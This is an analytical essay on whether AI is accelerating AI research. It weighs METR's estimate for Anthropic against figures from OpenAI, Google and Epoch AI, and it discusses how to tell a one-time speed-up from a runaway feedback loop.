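Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much more productive research labour would have to be. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Progress in capability comes from more training compute and from better methods. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so if overall progress is now twice as fast, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. For example, if each source used to supply half of the progress, methods would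 have to improve three times as fast, since 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so she squares the range and concludes that labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

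Cotra's estimate of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, which she finds surprising. The agreement is only weak support for her estimate, because the estimate is very sensitive to her assumptions. Under Kwa's formula, a 3.5-fold speed-up is enough to double research, mainly because he doesn't assume that better methods must make up for training compute growing no faster than before. Nobody has measured the exponents in either formula well enough to choose between 3.5 and ten.

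### Do other companies show the same acceleration?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI performs on real research tasks rather than benchmarks. It produced the figures itself, and no outsider has had METR's kind of access to check them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete tasks of different lengths on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
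|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varies greatly by task. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. They are still clearly useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62 per cent more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months.

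Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees these data as evidence against forecasts of an imminent takeoff. Many of those forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, which had reached roughly twelve hours by early 2026. On OpenAI's real tasks in October, agents still failed more than half the time at work that takes a person two to four hours. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities because they can only include tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and most real work is messier. METR's *Notes* supports him with the finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark.

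So Naam is right about the level. Whether real tasks also show slower growth depends on how reliable an agent has to be. Suppose the two groups in the table are typically three-hour and six-hour tasks, and the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the length doubles. The table then implies these horizons:

| Chance of success | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
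|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50 per cent horizon doubles about every five months, slightly slower than METR's 131 days, while the 80 per cent horizon has hardly changed. The second row is weak evidence on its own because it extends the trend to tasks far shorter than any in the data, but it agrees with Naam's report that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Agents seem to be completing long tasks more often without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This limits how much they can speed up research, since somebody still has to check their work.

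Google's October safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), seems to contradict METR's conclusion. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. These two findings are consistent if the parts people still do limit the overall pace, as steps that can't go faster would in any process.

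Google assessed itself here, just as OpenAI produced its own figures. But Google's assessment needn't conflict with the study of Anthropic. Companies may differ in how heavily they use AI and in how good their internal models are, and a finding of no significant acceleration doesn't rule out a small one. If Anthropic's true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the gap between the two companies could be modest.

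Kirgis and colleagues tested more directly whether AI agents can do research by themselves. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written the papers rejected the agents' work. The experiment's design is unusually good because the answers weren't in any training data and the judges knew the problems thoroughly. However, two cases can't establish a success rate. Agents that succeeded half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such experiments, and agents that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would fail both times in about one in 20. The judges may also have been harder to satisfy because they knew how they had answered the questions themselves.

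The result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and not yet by working on its own. METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

### Acceleration without self-improvement

AI progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to the earlier part of each record, including a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date), and checked which one best predicted the later data. This is a fairer test than checking which curve fits best, because a flexible curve can match the data it was fitted to and still predict new data poorly.

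Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. People invented the methods behind those models, so the acceleration came from a new way of using compute, not from a feedback loop. A curve fitted to the same years could easily have looked like a runaway. METR's attribution to AI therefore matters as much as its 1.9 figure, because without it, Anthropic's past year could be another step that came from methods people invented.

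### Earlier estimates

METR's study makes several statements from earlier in 2026 out of date, at least for Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a large one. Some of these estimates may have been right at the time, since the effect seems to have grown quickly.

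That is harder to say of Anthropic's position in August. The company's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold. Anthropic considered a higher true figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

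That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. In the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Whether METR's figures meet the threshold depends on how one reads the rule, because they show that the overall rate of progress has roughly doubled and that most of the increase is probably due to AI, but that AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7.

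Naam's September calculation that the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself also predates the study. He may need to revise it using newer data, but a doubled pace doesn't refute it.

### One gain or a runaway?

If AI speeds up only part of AI research, the pace of research can double once and then stop rising. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could get through twice as many ideas in the same time, but further improvements in coding models would add nothing. The pace would rise again only when AI got better at deciding what to try. In a runaway, by contrast, each improvement in the models raises the pace further.

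The two can look nearly the same at first. Suppose an index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30. The extra 15 points a year might halve every six months as the easy ideas run out. The pace might stay at 30. Or it might double with every 30 points gained, which would be a runaway. The table shows how many points the models would gain from now on in each case.

| Months from now | Extra pace fades | Pace stays at 30 | Pace doubles every 30 points |
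|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 23 | 30 | 51 |
| 18 | 32 | 45 | infinite after about 17 months |

No real index could tell the columns apart after three months. Even after a year of data, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would correspond to about 22 to 42 points a year on this scale. Another year of scores should therefore be enough to detect a runaway as strong as the one in the last column, but might not be enough to distinguish a fading gain from a lasting one. A weak runaway would take much longer to detect.

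Cotra argues that AI would have to keep contributing more just to maintain the doubled pace. If ideas get harder to find, research effort has to grow exponentially for progress to stay steady. Tadepalli estimated that research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Sustaining a doubled pace of improvement in methods would require research effort to grow by a factor of 2.4², or about 5.8, each year. Hiring supplies a factor of 2.4, so AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by another 2.4 every year. The self-reported figures rose threefold between March and October, which would be more than enough if they were reliable.

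If Anthropic keeps up its present pace for another year without faster growth in compute, that will be good evidence that AI's contribution is still increasing. It won't show that the loop is running away, because the larger contribution may only just offset the harder problems. A runaway requires the pace itself to keep rising, and the forecasts that followed METR's study mostly assume that it will. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains would bring superintelligence within a year. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's own automation figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both fairly describe what would happen if the gains compounded, but one doubling isn't enough to show that they do.

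Some other readings would help to separate the cases sooner than the index can:

- **Time between equal gains.** If each new model brings the same improvement in less time than the last, with compute growing no faster, the loop is strengthening. If the intervals settle at the length of a training run, it is not.
- **Work done without people.** AI that only assists researchers can speed up no more people than the company employs. A rising share of useful results from agents working alone would remove that limit.
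- **Reliability on real tasks.** OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon should start to climb as fast as its 50 per cent horizon if people are about to stop checking most of the work.
- **The same measurement elsewhere.** Other companies can train on similar methods and buy similar chips. If Google still found no acceleration after using AI as heavily as Anthropic does, something specific to Anthropic would be the likelier cause.

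All of these depend on measurements that are getting harder to make. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, based on METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.
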